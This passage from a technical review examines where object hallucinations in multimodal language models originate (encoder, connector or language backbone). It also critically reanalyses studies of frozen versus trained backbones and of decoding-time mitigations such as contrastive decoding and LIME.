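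To establish a cause, Xu and colleagues changed the visual input or the encoder and measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on the three versions of POPE:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the picture | 73.9% |
| Picture reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| No change (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 84.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

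The first three rows show that LLaVA uses the picture and does worse with a bad one, but not why it makes mistakes when the picture is clear. A model whose clean-image errors all came from language priors would also do worse with noise added. The additional errors might even come from those priors, because a model that can't tell from the image whether there is a knife may rely more on what usually lies beside a fork.

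Noise can also hide a dog that is in the image, so most of the drop of 10 percentage points could come from missed objects rather than invented ones. The published averages do not separate the two.

The stronger encoder is better evidence because it reduced errors on clean pictures. The error rate fell from 15.8% to 13.6%, a reduction of about one error in seven. This could understate the encoder's share, since SigLIP makes mistakes too. It could also overstate it, since some of the gain may come from the connector or from further training of the backbone. SigLIP's vectors have a different length from CLIP's, so at least a new connector had to be trained, and Xu and colleagues do not describe that training.

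In their last test, Xu and colleagues searched for small changes to a picture that would reverse LLaVA's answer, altering each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. In 500 successful cases, the image vectors leaving the connector changed by 5.7% and the text vectors deep in the backbone by 2.6%. They infer that the weakness is in the visual representation, and they use pairs of original and altered pictures to retrain the model. But the search altered only the picture, so the image vectors were bound to change. It also used error signals from the whole model, so it would have exploited a weakness in the backbone just as readily.

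### False objects in the image vectors

If an invented object comes from the encoder, the image vectors should contain signs of it before the model writes anything. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in LLaVA. They asked it to describe COCO pictures, recorded its internal vectors at every position, and trained a simple classifier to predict from each vector which objects the description would mention.

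They then applied the classifier to a picture of a skateboarder in mid-air, with no benches in it. The classifier gave "bench" a high probability at some image positions, and LLaVA then described two benches in the scene. The image comes before the prompt and the description in the model's input, and each position is affected only by earlier ones, so neither the prompt nor the earlier words of the description can have caused the high probability.

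This excludes one common explanation, that the model writes "ramp" and then "bench" because the words go together. The backbone could still be the source, because the classifier received the vectors from all of the backbone's layers as well as those that entered the first layer. A co-occurrence prior can also act on image vectors, so by the later layers the backbone could have combined signs of a ramp and a park and added a bench because benches are common there.

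The classifier also learned from what LLaVA mentioned, not from what the pictures contained. It may have learned that LLaVA tends to mention benches when describing skateboarders. If so, predicting the mistake doesn't show that the model has represented a bench. Tan and colleagues show only this example and say the false belief "may originate from the image-perception stage". Testing that would require training a classifier on the connector's output alone, with true labels, and applying it to many invented objects.

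### Wrong answers despite the right information

Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, made an early attempt to count how many errors begin in the encoder. They attached an object detector to the image encoder of MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4, and compared the detector's results with the model's answers to 3,000 POPE questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
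| Detector right | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

The detector was right on 308 (62%) of the 499 questions that the model got wrong. Shang and colleagues report 74.58% because they divide 308 by 413, a total that includes the 105 questions that only the model got right and leaves out the 191 that both got wrong.

They conclude that the connector is mainly responsible. The table supports the weaker conclusion that the encoder's output was usually good enough for a trained detector. It cannot show whether the connector distorted this output or the backbone did not use it.

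The encoder still matters in these results. The model was wrong on 11% of the questions that the detector got right and on 65% of those that the detector got wrong. Some of that overlap probably comes from bad labels, which would make a correct detector and a correct model both look wrong. At the 5.5% label error rate reported with the corrected version of POPE, about 165 of the 3,000 questions would be mislabeled.

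When the team added the detected objects to the prompt as text, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.8%. The detector alone was right 90.1% of the time. So the model could use a list of objects well even when the list contained mistakes, and it did better when it received the same kind of information as text rather than as vectors.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, went further and looked for the missing information after the connector. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in a picture. If the model called a red traffic light green, they took the vectors for the patches that showed the light and converted them into word scores at each layer of the backbone. One classifier then judged from the ranking of the words whether "red" stood out from the other colours, and another judged whether the vectors identified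 the object. The image comes before the question, so the question could not have influenced these vectors.

Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifiers can also find evidence that is not there, so the team calculated a lower bound on the true share μ:

μ ≥ 1 − P(no evidence found) / P(no evidence found after adding noise to the object).

Both probabilities are for questions the model got wrong. For LLaVA, the first is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. If the method's assumptions hold, missing visual evidence explains at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's.

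Veikherman and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which they had found evidence and 12% of the others, as one would expect if the evidence was real. About three quarters of the first group remained, so weak attention to the object is only part of the explanation.

Most of these errors therefore cannot have come from an encoder or connector that failed to pass on the colour. But the result does not apply directly to invented objects. Researchers can check whether the patches containing a red traffic light suggest "red", but a knife that isn't in the picture has no patches to check. To show that a model had the information to reject the knife, they would have to show that the encoder represented nothing in the picture as resembling one.

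*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar split in newer models. It examines 83 cases in which changing the picture barely affected Qwen3-VL's answer. In all six models tested, a simple classifier could use the encoder's output to distinguish the changed pictures from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. The paper attributes the insensitivity to a failure to use visual information. But detecting a change in a picture is easier than identifying what it shows, so the encoder's output may still have lacked information the model needed to answer.

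### Perception errors in the newest models

Many of the mistakes that the best models of late 2026 still make on easy questions involve pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

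This figure is a poor measure of hallucination itself. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. A model that gets either wrong has not named an absent object, although a wrong colour does count as an attribute hallucination. The share also depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so it shows where known failures persist but not how common such errors are in ordinary use.

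"Visual perception" here is also a kind of task, not a component of the model. A model could name the wrong colour because its encoder missed the right one or because its backbone failed to use what the encoder captured. Veikherman and colleagues found that the backbone was mostly the cause in their smaller models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on seven kinds of perception that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses. It shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't separate encoder errors from backbone errors either.

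Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual questions than with text. This seems to point to the encoder, since reasoning cannot restore a detail that the encoder never captured. But reasoning may also not help with a detail that the backbone cannot put into words, such as the invented shapes in the matching task of Shahgir and colleagues.

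## What changes when the language model is frozen, trained or replaced?

If a multimodal model invents objects because of its language model's text-only training, replacing the language model should change which objects it invents, and training the language model on images should change its errors. Several studies have made these comparisons, though most changed something else at the same time. They show that the language model affects how much a multimodal model hallucinates, but they don't show that text-only training caused it to invent objects.

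### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To test the effect of training the backbone, researchers would build two models from the same text model, encoder and connector design, train both on the same data for the same number of steps, and freeze the backbone in only one. To test the effect of replacing the backbone, they would change only the text model, although each text model would need its own connector. They would repeat each training run because results can vary by chance between runs of the same recipe.

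A fair comparison also needs the rates of both omission and hallucination. Testing whether hallucinations are inherited from the original text model requires a list of the objects each model hallucinates, to compare with the objects to which the text model assigns high probability. The studies below report error rates instead. A lower error rate after training could mean that the backbone lost a language prior or that it made better use of the image.

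### IDEFICS before and after full training

IDEFICS is an open model based on Flamingo's design, with a frozen LLaMA backbone. For a second version, its developers trained all nine billion parameters, including LLaMA's, on instruction datasets. Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions on COCO images in *Beyond Task Performance*, a study of ten models.

Their main comparison used a prompt borrowed from the Flamingo paper, which contains two example captions without their images. CHAIRₛ was 31.4% for the frozen version and 18.3% for the trained one, and Shukor and colleagues credit part of the improvement to unfreezing the language model. But their other results show how much depends on the prompt:

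| Examples in the prompt | CHAIRₛ, frozen | CHAIRₛ, trained | CHAIRᵢ, frozen | CHAIRᵢ, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Two captions without images | 31.4% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 17.0% |
| Four captions with images | 9.4% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 32 captions with images | 9.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 2.6% |

Without examples, the frozen version has the lower CHAIRₛ but the higher CHAIRᵢ. A difference in the number of objects named would explain this. If each faulty caption contains exactly one invented object, then

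CHAIRₛ / CHAIRᵢ = object mentions / captions.

On that assumption, the frozen version named about 0.9 objects per caption and the trained one about 1.3. The trained version was more accurate per object named but had more chances to make a mistake. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against training, especially since the trained version has the lower CHAIRᵢ with every prompt.

The prompt had a larger effect than the training. Adding two captions of other images to the prompt raised the frozen version's CHAIRₛ from 5% to 31%. The model may have copied objects from those captions, but the study doesn't list the hallucinated objects.

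Comparing the trained and frozen versions doesn't isolate the effect of unfreezing LLaMA, because the trained version also learned from new data. With four examples in the prompt, the trained version's captions scored 134 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with 101 for the frozen version. Smaller models trained specifically on COCO captions score about the same as the trained version, so it may have learned from the new data what COCO captions usually mention. Separating the two effects would require training a version on the same instructions with LLaMA still frozen.

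### Does training make a model more willing to decline?

Shukor and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer questions unrelated to the image. About 22% of their 8,000 questions were of this kind, and the correct response to these was the keyword "doesnotapply". They conclude that unfreezing the language model helps.

The trained version of IDEFICS has an advantage over the frozen one only when the prompt contains many examples. With four examples, the F1 for declining to answer was 30% for the trained version and 32% for the frozen one. With 16 examples, the scores were 61% and 60%, and with 32 they were 73% and 67%.

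The frozen version's own improvement is better evidence of what it inherited from the language model. Its F1 more than doubled between four and 32 examples, although its weights and the way it encoded images stayed the same. If it inherited a habit of answering every question, the examples easily overrode that habit. Some of the gain may come from learning the keyword, which no model would produce without being shown it. The test also leaves out questions that are relevant to the image but cannot be answered from it, such as a question about a person's name.

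### LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen backbone

Shukor and Cord built variants of LLaVA-1.5 that come closer to a controlled comparison. One differs from the original only in that its language model, Vicuna, stayed frozen, with the same data, number of steps and training settings. Two other frozen variants skipped the first stage of training, which normally prepares the connector, and one of these also used a small transformer as its connector.

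They measured how closely the image vectors inside the backbone resembled the text vectors. After each layer l, they averaged the image vectors into one vector p̂ₗ and the vectors of the accompanying text into another, t̂ₗ, and calculated the cosine similarity:

Sₗ = (p̂ₗ · t̂ₗ) / (‖p̂ₗ‖ ‖t̂ₗ‖).

Similarity was higher in the original LLaVA-1.5 than in the variant that differed only in having a frozen backbone, so training the backbone brought the two kinds of vector closer together. Higher similarity went with less hallucination on POPE and COCO, both across the variants and across successive training stages of one variant.

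A correlation across four variants only weakly supports Shukor and Cord's view that poor alignment is the main cause of hallucination. Skipping the first stage of training could lower similarity and raise hallucination without one causing the other. The comparison over time has the same problem, because a model usually improves at many things at once during training. An average over all the image vectors is also a poor indicator of whether they represent a small object, such as a knife. When Jing and colleagues trained LLaVA's connector to increase this kind of similarity, the model's accuracy on POPE hardly changed.

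The comparison between the original and the first frozen variant is more useful than the correlation and, unlike the IDEFICS comparison, holds the data fixed. The trend in the paper's plot of hallucination against similarity suggests that the trained backbone hallucinated less. But training could have helped the backbone use the image vectors without weakening any association it had learned from text.

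Developers can also freeze only part of the backbone. *PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) feeds sound into the backbone only through its attention layers, so the audio vectors bypass the feed-forward layers. Freezing the feed-forward layers caused no significant loss of performance. The main experiments measure classification, captioning and reasoning, not how often the model invents sounds. Guo and colleagues attribute language priors in LLaVA-1.5 to feed-forward layers, so comparing that rate with these layers frozen and with them trained would be a good test of whether the hallucinations come from the language model.

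### Larger backbones, more data and sharper images

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared backbones of different sizes in *HallE-Control*. They prompted the models for descriptions of about 100 words so that short descriptions would not have an advantage. GPT-4 then extracted the objects from 100 such descriptions and compared them with the annotations. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall on POPE's popular questions.

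| Model | Backbone during instruction training | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ | Coverage | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | trained | 25.3% | 82% | 33.6% | 63% |
| LLaVA-13B | trained | 23.8% | 79% | 33.6% | 50% |
| LLaVA-33B | trained | 21.8% | 82% | 31.3% | 46% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | frozen | 22.3% | 72% | 29.8% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | frozen | 16.7% | 64% | 33.6% | 31% |

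Zhai and colleagues conclude that the size of the language model is not a primary factor in hallucination. LLaVA's descriptions fit that conclusion, but InstructBLIP's CHAIRᵢ fell by a quarter with the larger language model. It fell even though both versions named about eight objects per description and the larger one covered more of the annotated objects.

InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen, so the improvement must come from the larger language model, the connector trained to work with it, or both. This is evidence that hallucination depends partly on something the language model learned from text. It is not evidence that the model learned the wrong associations, because the larger model may be better at using the image vectors.

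Changing the training data affected LLaVA-7B's descriptions at least as much as changing the size of its backbone. When the instruction data grew from 80,000 to 158,000 examples, CHAIRᵢ rose from 19.7% to 25.3%, although the descriptions still named about nine objects on average. With a different set of 2.4 million examples, CHAIRᵢ was 23.3%, but the descriptions were almost three times as long and named 18 objects on average. On POPE, accuracy rose slightly with 158,000 examples and fell only with the largest set, although Zhai and colleagues say that more data increased hallucination on both kinds of test.

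With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 backbone, raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels per side also lowered CHAIRᵢ from 19.3% to 16.0%, while coverage stayed about the same. The study reports a worse result at 112 pixels, but all five figures in that table row match those for a different model at 224 pixels, which looks like a copying error.

### Replacing one text model with another

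The models that Shukor and colleagues tested include two pairs from OpenFlamingo, another open model built on Flamingo's design. The main difference within each pair is that one version uses a plain frozen language model and the other uses the same language model after instruction training on text.

| Frozen backbone | CHAIRₛ, plain → instruction-trained | CHAIRᵢ, plain → instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
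| MPT-1B | 6.9% → 9.1% | 6.6% → 8.6% |
| RedPajama-3B | 8.4% → 7.3% | 7.7% → 6.6% |

The two MPT versions used the same encoder and the same amounts of training data, and they scored almost the same on CIDEr. Instruction training on text alone therefore seems able to change how often a multimodal model invents objects. But the RedPajama pair changed in the opposite direction, and the paper is inconsistent about whether both RedPajama versions received some extra training data. Each version was trained only once, so the differences could also be due to chance.

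*Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows LLaVA-1.5's training recipe but replaces Vicuna with smaller, newer models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. It tests each version on POPE and on AutoHallusion, which uses images made to conflict with what a model would predict.

| Backbone | POPE F1 | POPE precision | POPE recall | AutoHallusion accuracy |
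|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86.1% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 86.8% | 93.4% | 81.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.2% | 93.9% | 78.0% | 53.2% |

On POPE, the three models were almost equally likely to say that an absent object was present. The published scores imply rates between 5% and 7%. On AutoHallusion, Qwen2.5 did about nine points better than the others. This roughly fits the idea that a backbone's priors matter mostly when the image contradicts them, but Qwen2.5 could also be better at following instructions or reasoning about unusual scenes.

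The comparison has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, so any of the models could have learned its associations from image data. The Vicuna version may have kept its vision encoder frozen, as the original LLaVA-1.5 did. One of the AutoHallusion figures must also be wrong, because Llama 3.2's overall score is lower than both scores it combines (45.7% on synthetic images and 44.8% on real ones).

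### A comparison of released models

In May 2026, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, published a broader comparison, covering seven aspects of how developers design and train multimodal models. They built a test called CoSimUE from 500 COCO images and 502 edited versions. It has three parts:

- *Co-occurrence pairs:* GPT-5 suggests objects that would fit a scene, and an image generator adds them. A question such as "Is there a seagull in the image?" then has a different answer for the original and the edited image.
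- *Similarity pairs:* The generator makes small random changes to the image, to test whether a model confuses objects that look alike.
- *Uncertain questions:* The image does not contain the answer to these 100 questions, such as who owns a car. Six language models judge how uncertain each reply sounds.

As on VideoHallucer, a model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the comparisons most relevant to the backbone, followed by three other changes to compare the size of their effects.

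| What changed | Models | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone | LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna 7B → 13B | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Larger frozen backbone | BLIP-2, FlanT5 XL → XXL | 30.9% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 31.0% |
| Larger frozen backbone | InstructBLIP, FlanT5 XL → XXL | 9.2% → 24.0% | 27.5% → 39.1% |
| Different backbone | LLaVA-1.5, LLaMA → Vicuna | 32.7% → 34.9% | 46.3% → 47.7% |
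| Different backbone | LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna → Mistral | 61.0% → 62.6% | 71.8% → 72.2% |
| Different frozen backbone | MiniGPT-4, LLaMA → Vicuna | 24.4% → 26.0% | 26.6% → 27.0% |
| More weights trained | LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA → full training | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
| More training stages and weights | mPLUG-Owl, pretraining → LoRA → full training | 6.8% → 17.5% → 27.2% | 17.8% → 25.3% → 33.3% |
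| Higher resolution | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 224 → 336 pixels | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
| Connector trained on instructions | BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP, FlanT5 XXL | 32.3% → 24.0% | 31.0% → 39.1% |
| Higher resolution and better data | LLaVA-1.5-7B → LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.9% → 61.0% | 47.7% → 71.8% |

He et al. conclude that larger and better-trained language models reduce co-occurrence errors, and that better encoders reduce confusion between similar objects. They say their results mainly reflect differences in architecture because they did no further training. But different teams had already trained the models on different data, and testing them under the same conditions does not remove that difference.

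The gains from a different backbone are also very small. The main results imply a total of 338 co-occurrence pairs, so LLaVA-1.6's gain from a larger Vicuna is five more correct pairs. The scores of the three replacement backbones in the table do not correspond to whole numbers of pairs. They may be averages or come from a different set of questions, but either way they are weak evidence for an effect of one or two points.

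The gains of mPLUG-Owl, an open model, are not strong evidence that training more of the model helps. Its pretrained version scored far below chance, which suggests that it gave the same answer to both images or did not answer as instructed. Full training raised its co-occurrence score to 27%, about the level of random guessing. The model could have made that gain just by giving the same answer to both images less often, without better vision or weaker language priors.

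BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP make a more informative pair, because both can use the same frozen language model. He and colleagues treat the step between them as a change in visual processing and credit it partly to the Q-Former, but BLIP-2 already had one. The main difference is that InstructBLIP's developers trained the Q-Former on instructions. If every answer was a plain "yes" or "no", the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply these rates:

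| Model with frozen FlanT5 XXL | Wrong "yes" when the answer was "no" | Wrong "no" when the answer was "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 18% | 51% |
| InstructBLIP | 57% | 17% |

The rate of wrong "yes" answers tripled although the language model stayed the same. A model's tendency to say "yes" can therefore depend heavily on its connector, and does not necessarily come from text even when the language model is frozen.

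The results on the uncertain questions support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more uncertain, LLaVA-1.5 scored 12, MiniGPT-4 scored 45 and LLaVA-1.6 scored 57. All three use a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which is frozen only in MiniGPT-4. If a habit of answering when unsure came mainly from Vicuna, their scores should have been closer together. However, the judges scored how uncertain the text sounded, so a vague or confused reply could score as high as an honest "I can't tell".

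GLM-4.5 did best on the paired questions, with 85% of all pairs correct. He et al. credit its deeper language model, its larger number of attention heads and a module for locating objects. They had no version without these features, so its score cannot show which of them helped.

### Do the associations come from text or from captions?

Even in a clean comparison, a model with a frozen backbone could have learned its associations from captions rather than from text-only pretraining. Zhai and colleagues explain how this could happen. If a training caption mentions an object that the encoder cannot detect, the model cannot connect the word to anything in the image, so it learns to predict the word from other words instead.

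Suppose the encoder never detects small knives, and 40% of the training captions for images with a fork also mention a knife. If the model gives "knife" a probability q in these cases, its average training loss is

L(q) = −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.4. Training therefore teaches the model to give "knife" a probability of 40% whenever it detects a fork, including in images without a knife. More data of the same kind would only make this estimate more exact.

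Freezing the language model does not prevent the multimodal model from learning associations between objects from its training captions. The same loss still trains the connector, which can learn to turn visual signs of a fork into vectors that make the frozen language model more likely to write "knife".

Zhai and colleagues found some support for this explanation in LLaVA's training data, which GPT-4 wrote from COCO's annotations. GPT-4 had to mention every annotated object, including some so small or hidden that people had trouble finding them, but it added none of its own. The benefit of higher resolution fits this explanation, since an encoder that detects more objects leaves fewer to guess, but it would also fit if the guesses came from text. They did not measure how many of the objects in the training captions CLIP fails to detect.

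To control such guesses, they then kept the multimodal model frozen and trained one additional linear layer on 33,000 descriptions. Some descriptions included only objects the model could detect, while others also included marked guesses. At one end of an adjustable scale, the model describes only what it detects, and at the other it also adds likely objects and marks them. The method reduced hallucination by 44% compared with LLaVA-7B without lowering coverage. This suggests that the frozen model probably already distinguished, to some degree, between objects it detected and objects it guessed, but it doesn't show where the model learned to guess.

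Running a frozen model with and without an image would help separate the two sources. If "knife" is a likely word after "fork" only when the model receives an image with a fork but no knife, the encoder or connector must be involved. Researchers could also train two connectors for the same frozen backbone, one on ordinary captions and one on captions in which forks and knives rarely appear together. If only the model with the first connector mentioned knives that weren't in the image, the captions would be the source.

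The reverse experiment changes the language model's training text and keeps the image training fixed. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained 16 language models from scratch, each with 3 billion parameters and the same amount of text, but each on a different source, such as literature, computer code or web pages. All 16 then received the same encoder, connector design and image training, with the examples in the same order. This controls the comparison far better than choosing among released models.

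Han and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about which object or scene an image showed. The model trained on web pages did best, especially for objects that filled less than 60% of the image. They suggest this is because web pages mention a wider range of things, including small details. In other experiments, performance on perception tasks depended more on the encoder and the image training than on the text.

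A backbone's text training can therefore affect whether the finished model recognises an object. But these questions always offer a correct option, so they don't show how often a model would invent an object unprompted, or which object it would invent. The same method could test directly whether invented objects come from patterns in the text. Researchers could train one language model on ordinary text and another on text edited so that forks and knives rarely occur together, then give both the same image training and count how often each reports a knife that isn't in the image.

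## How far can hallucination be reduced at generation time, without retraining?

Retraining a frozen language model could weaken some of the abilities that freezing protects. Several methods leave all the weights unchanged and alter only how the model chooses its next word. The best known, contrastive decoding, compares each word's score with and without the image and favours words that the image makes more likely. Published gains are often large, but for the most studied methods much of the gain disappears when the baseline is a model that always picks its most likely word.

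These methods suit frozen backbones particularly well because a frozen backbone's scores without the image are the same as the original text model's. In LLaVA-1.5, subtracting the scores computed without the image also removes some of what the backbone learned from image data.

### How contrastive decoding works

A model gives every candidate word w a score s(w) and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s(w)). Let s_m be the score with the image and s_u the score without it. Contrastive decoding adds α times the difference to the original score:

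s_new(w) = s_m(w) + α [s_m(w) − s_u(w)] = (1 + α) s_m(w) − α s_u(w).

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and many methods use α = 1. Bayes' rule gives the difference a meaning. If the two sets of probabilities are consistent with each other, then

log p(w | image, text) − log p(w | text) = log p(image | w, text) − log p(image | text).

The last term is the same for every word, so the difference measures how well the word accounts for the image. Contrastive decoding gives this visual evidence a weight of 1 + α and the language prior a weight of 1.

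Suppose a picture shows bread and a knife but no fork, and the model is choosing between two words with α = 1:

| Word | Score with image | Score without | New score | Probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 55% → 17% |
| bread | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 | 45% → 83% |

The same rule can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the picture does contain a fork, along with a shiny object that resembles a spoon. "Fork" scores 2.4 with the image and 2.3 without it, while "spoon" scores 2.0 with the image and 1.0 without it. The model at first gives "fork" a probability of 60%, but after subtraction it gives "spoon" 62%. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtraction helps only if the image raises the score of the right word more than that of the wrong one.

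Subtraction can also promote absurd words that were initially unlikely. Many methods therefore first discard any word whose original probability is below a fraction β (often 0.1) of the top word's. If "no" has a probability of 91.2%, the cutoff is 9.12%, and a "yes" at 8.8% is discarded before any subtraction.

### What the methods compare

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a noisy copy. M3ID, from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), and NoLan use the model's output without an image for the comparison instead. Similar methods exist for audio and video.

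| Method | Real input | Compared with | Meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | image | the same image with noise | guesses made when details are hard to see |
| M3ID, NoLan | image | no image | words that the text alone makes likely |
| Audio-aware decoding | sound | silence of the same length | answers given without hearing anything |
| TCD | video | the video with degraded timing | events expected regardless of their timing |

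VCD subtracts some real evidence along with the prior, because the noisy image still contains some information. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could still separate present from absent objects using LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors for the noisy image (AUROC 0.78).

*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) instead uses a different picture, on the grounds that language priors stay the same across images. But if both pictures contain bread, the subtraction also penalises the correct word "bread".

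M3ID increases the weight as the text gets longer. In the form that *CRoPS* (2026) gives, which simplifies to

αₜ = e^(λt) − 1,

t is the word's position. With λ = 0.02, the weight is 0.2 at position 10, 1.7 at position 50 and 6.4 at position 100. This fits the finding that absent objects tend to appear later in descriptions, but the weight depends only on position, not on whether the model is relying on text at that point.

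NoLan's adaptive version recalculates the weight at each word from the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

γ = ½ [D(p_m ‖ p_u) + D(p_u ‖ p_m)]

α = 0.8 [tanh(1/γ) + 1].

D is the KL divergence. α approaches 1.6 when the image hardly changes the probabilities, because γ is then small, and falls towards 0.8 when the image changes them a lot. In practice the weight α may vary little. The average divergences that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 give an α of about 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones. Much of the difference from their simpler version, which fixes α at 1, may therefore come from using a larger weight throughout.

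Temporal contrastive decoding (TCD), developed by the EventHallusion team, compares a video with a temporally degraded copy to suppress expected events, according to Liu and colleagues. A related method, MotionCD, uses the video played backwards for the comparison. A video of a person and a bicycle still shows both when played backwards, so this comparison can target an invented action but not an invented object.

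### OPERA and LIME

Other methods, including the interventions on attention heads described earlier, change what happens inside the model as it generates text. During the search for the next words, OPERA lowers the scores of continuations in which attention concentrates on a few earlier words, and goes back to choose again if the pattern persists. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it raised accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 77.9% to 79.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 70.0% to 73.7% for MiniGPT-4, but only from 86.4% to 86.7% for Qwen2.5-VL.

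Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, introduced LIME. Their starting point is relevance propagation, which traces a word's score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Let Φᵢ be the share that goes to input position i, and P the set of image or audio positions. Before each word, LIME takes a few optimisation steps to reduce

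L = −(1/|P|) Σᵢ∈P log [exp(Φᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Φₖ/τ)] + c · D(p_new ‖ p_old),

where k runs over all positions, and τ and c are constants. The first term shifts relevance from text to the image or sound, and the second keeps the word probabilities close to the original ones. LIME changes only the key and value vectors, which determine what attention selects and passes on, and discards the changes after each word.

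| Model | Measure | Before | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE accuracy, COCO images | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRₛ | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | real objects mentioned | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CHAIRₛ | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | real objects mentioned | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | F1, random absent sounds | 26.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | F1, adversarial absent sounds | 20.2% | 37.1% |
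| SALMONN-7B | F1, adversarial absent sounds | 20.0% | 26.0% |

The audio gains look smaller when the two kinds of error are counted separately. If F1 was calculated for "no" answers, as it usually is on this test, the share of absent sounds that Qwen2-Audio wrongly said were present in the adversarial questions fell from about 87% to 72%, but the share of present sounds it missed rose from 12% to 21%. Its accuracy on these questions rose only from 50.1% to 53.1%.

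### Much of the gain depends on the baseline

*Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) points out that VCD's published gains are measured against sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. If the model gives the correct "no" a probability of 91% and "yes" the other 9%, it still answers "yes" 9% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids this error because it always takes the most likely word.

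Ren and colleagues also compared NoLan with sampling. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding. The table gives its average accuracy on the three versions of POPE with COCO images.

| Method | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 81.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| Sampling with VCD | 84.7% | Ren and colleagues |
| Sampling with adaptive NoLan | 85.6% | Ren and colleagues |
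| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | Yin and colleagues |
| Greedy decoding with VCD | 85.6% | Yin and colleagues |
| The same adjustment to every "yes" score | 86.9% | Bendre and colleagues |
| LIME | 87.9% | Allouche and Keshet |

Setups differ between the studies, so one-point differences mean little. Still, NoLan's four-point gain over sampling is about the same as the gain from greedy decoding alone. LIME's 79.8% baseline is also closer to the sampling result, so LIME's advantage over greedy decoding may be closer to two points than eight.

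The measured gain also depends on how the question is worded. With the question template from the M3ID paper, Ren and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 64.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B under sampling, 70.3% with M3ID and 86.7% with NoLan. NoLan's accuracy is similar in both comparisons, but its gain is about 22 points here and 4 in the other.

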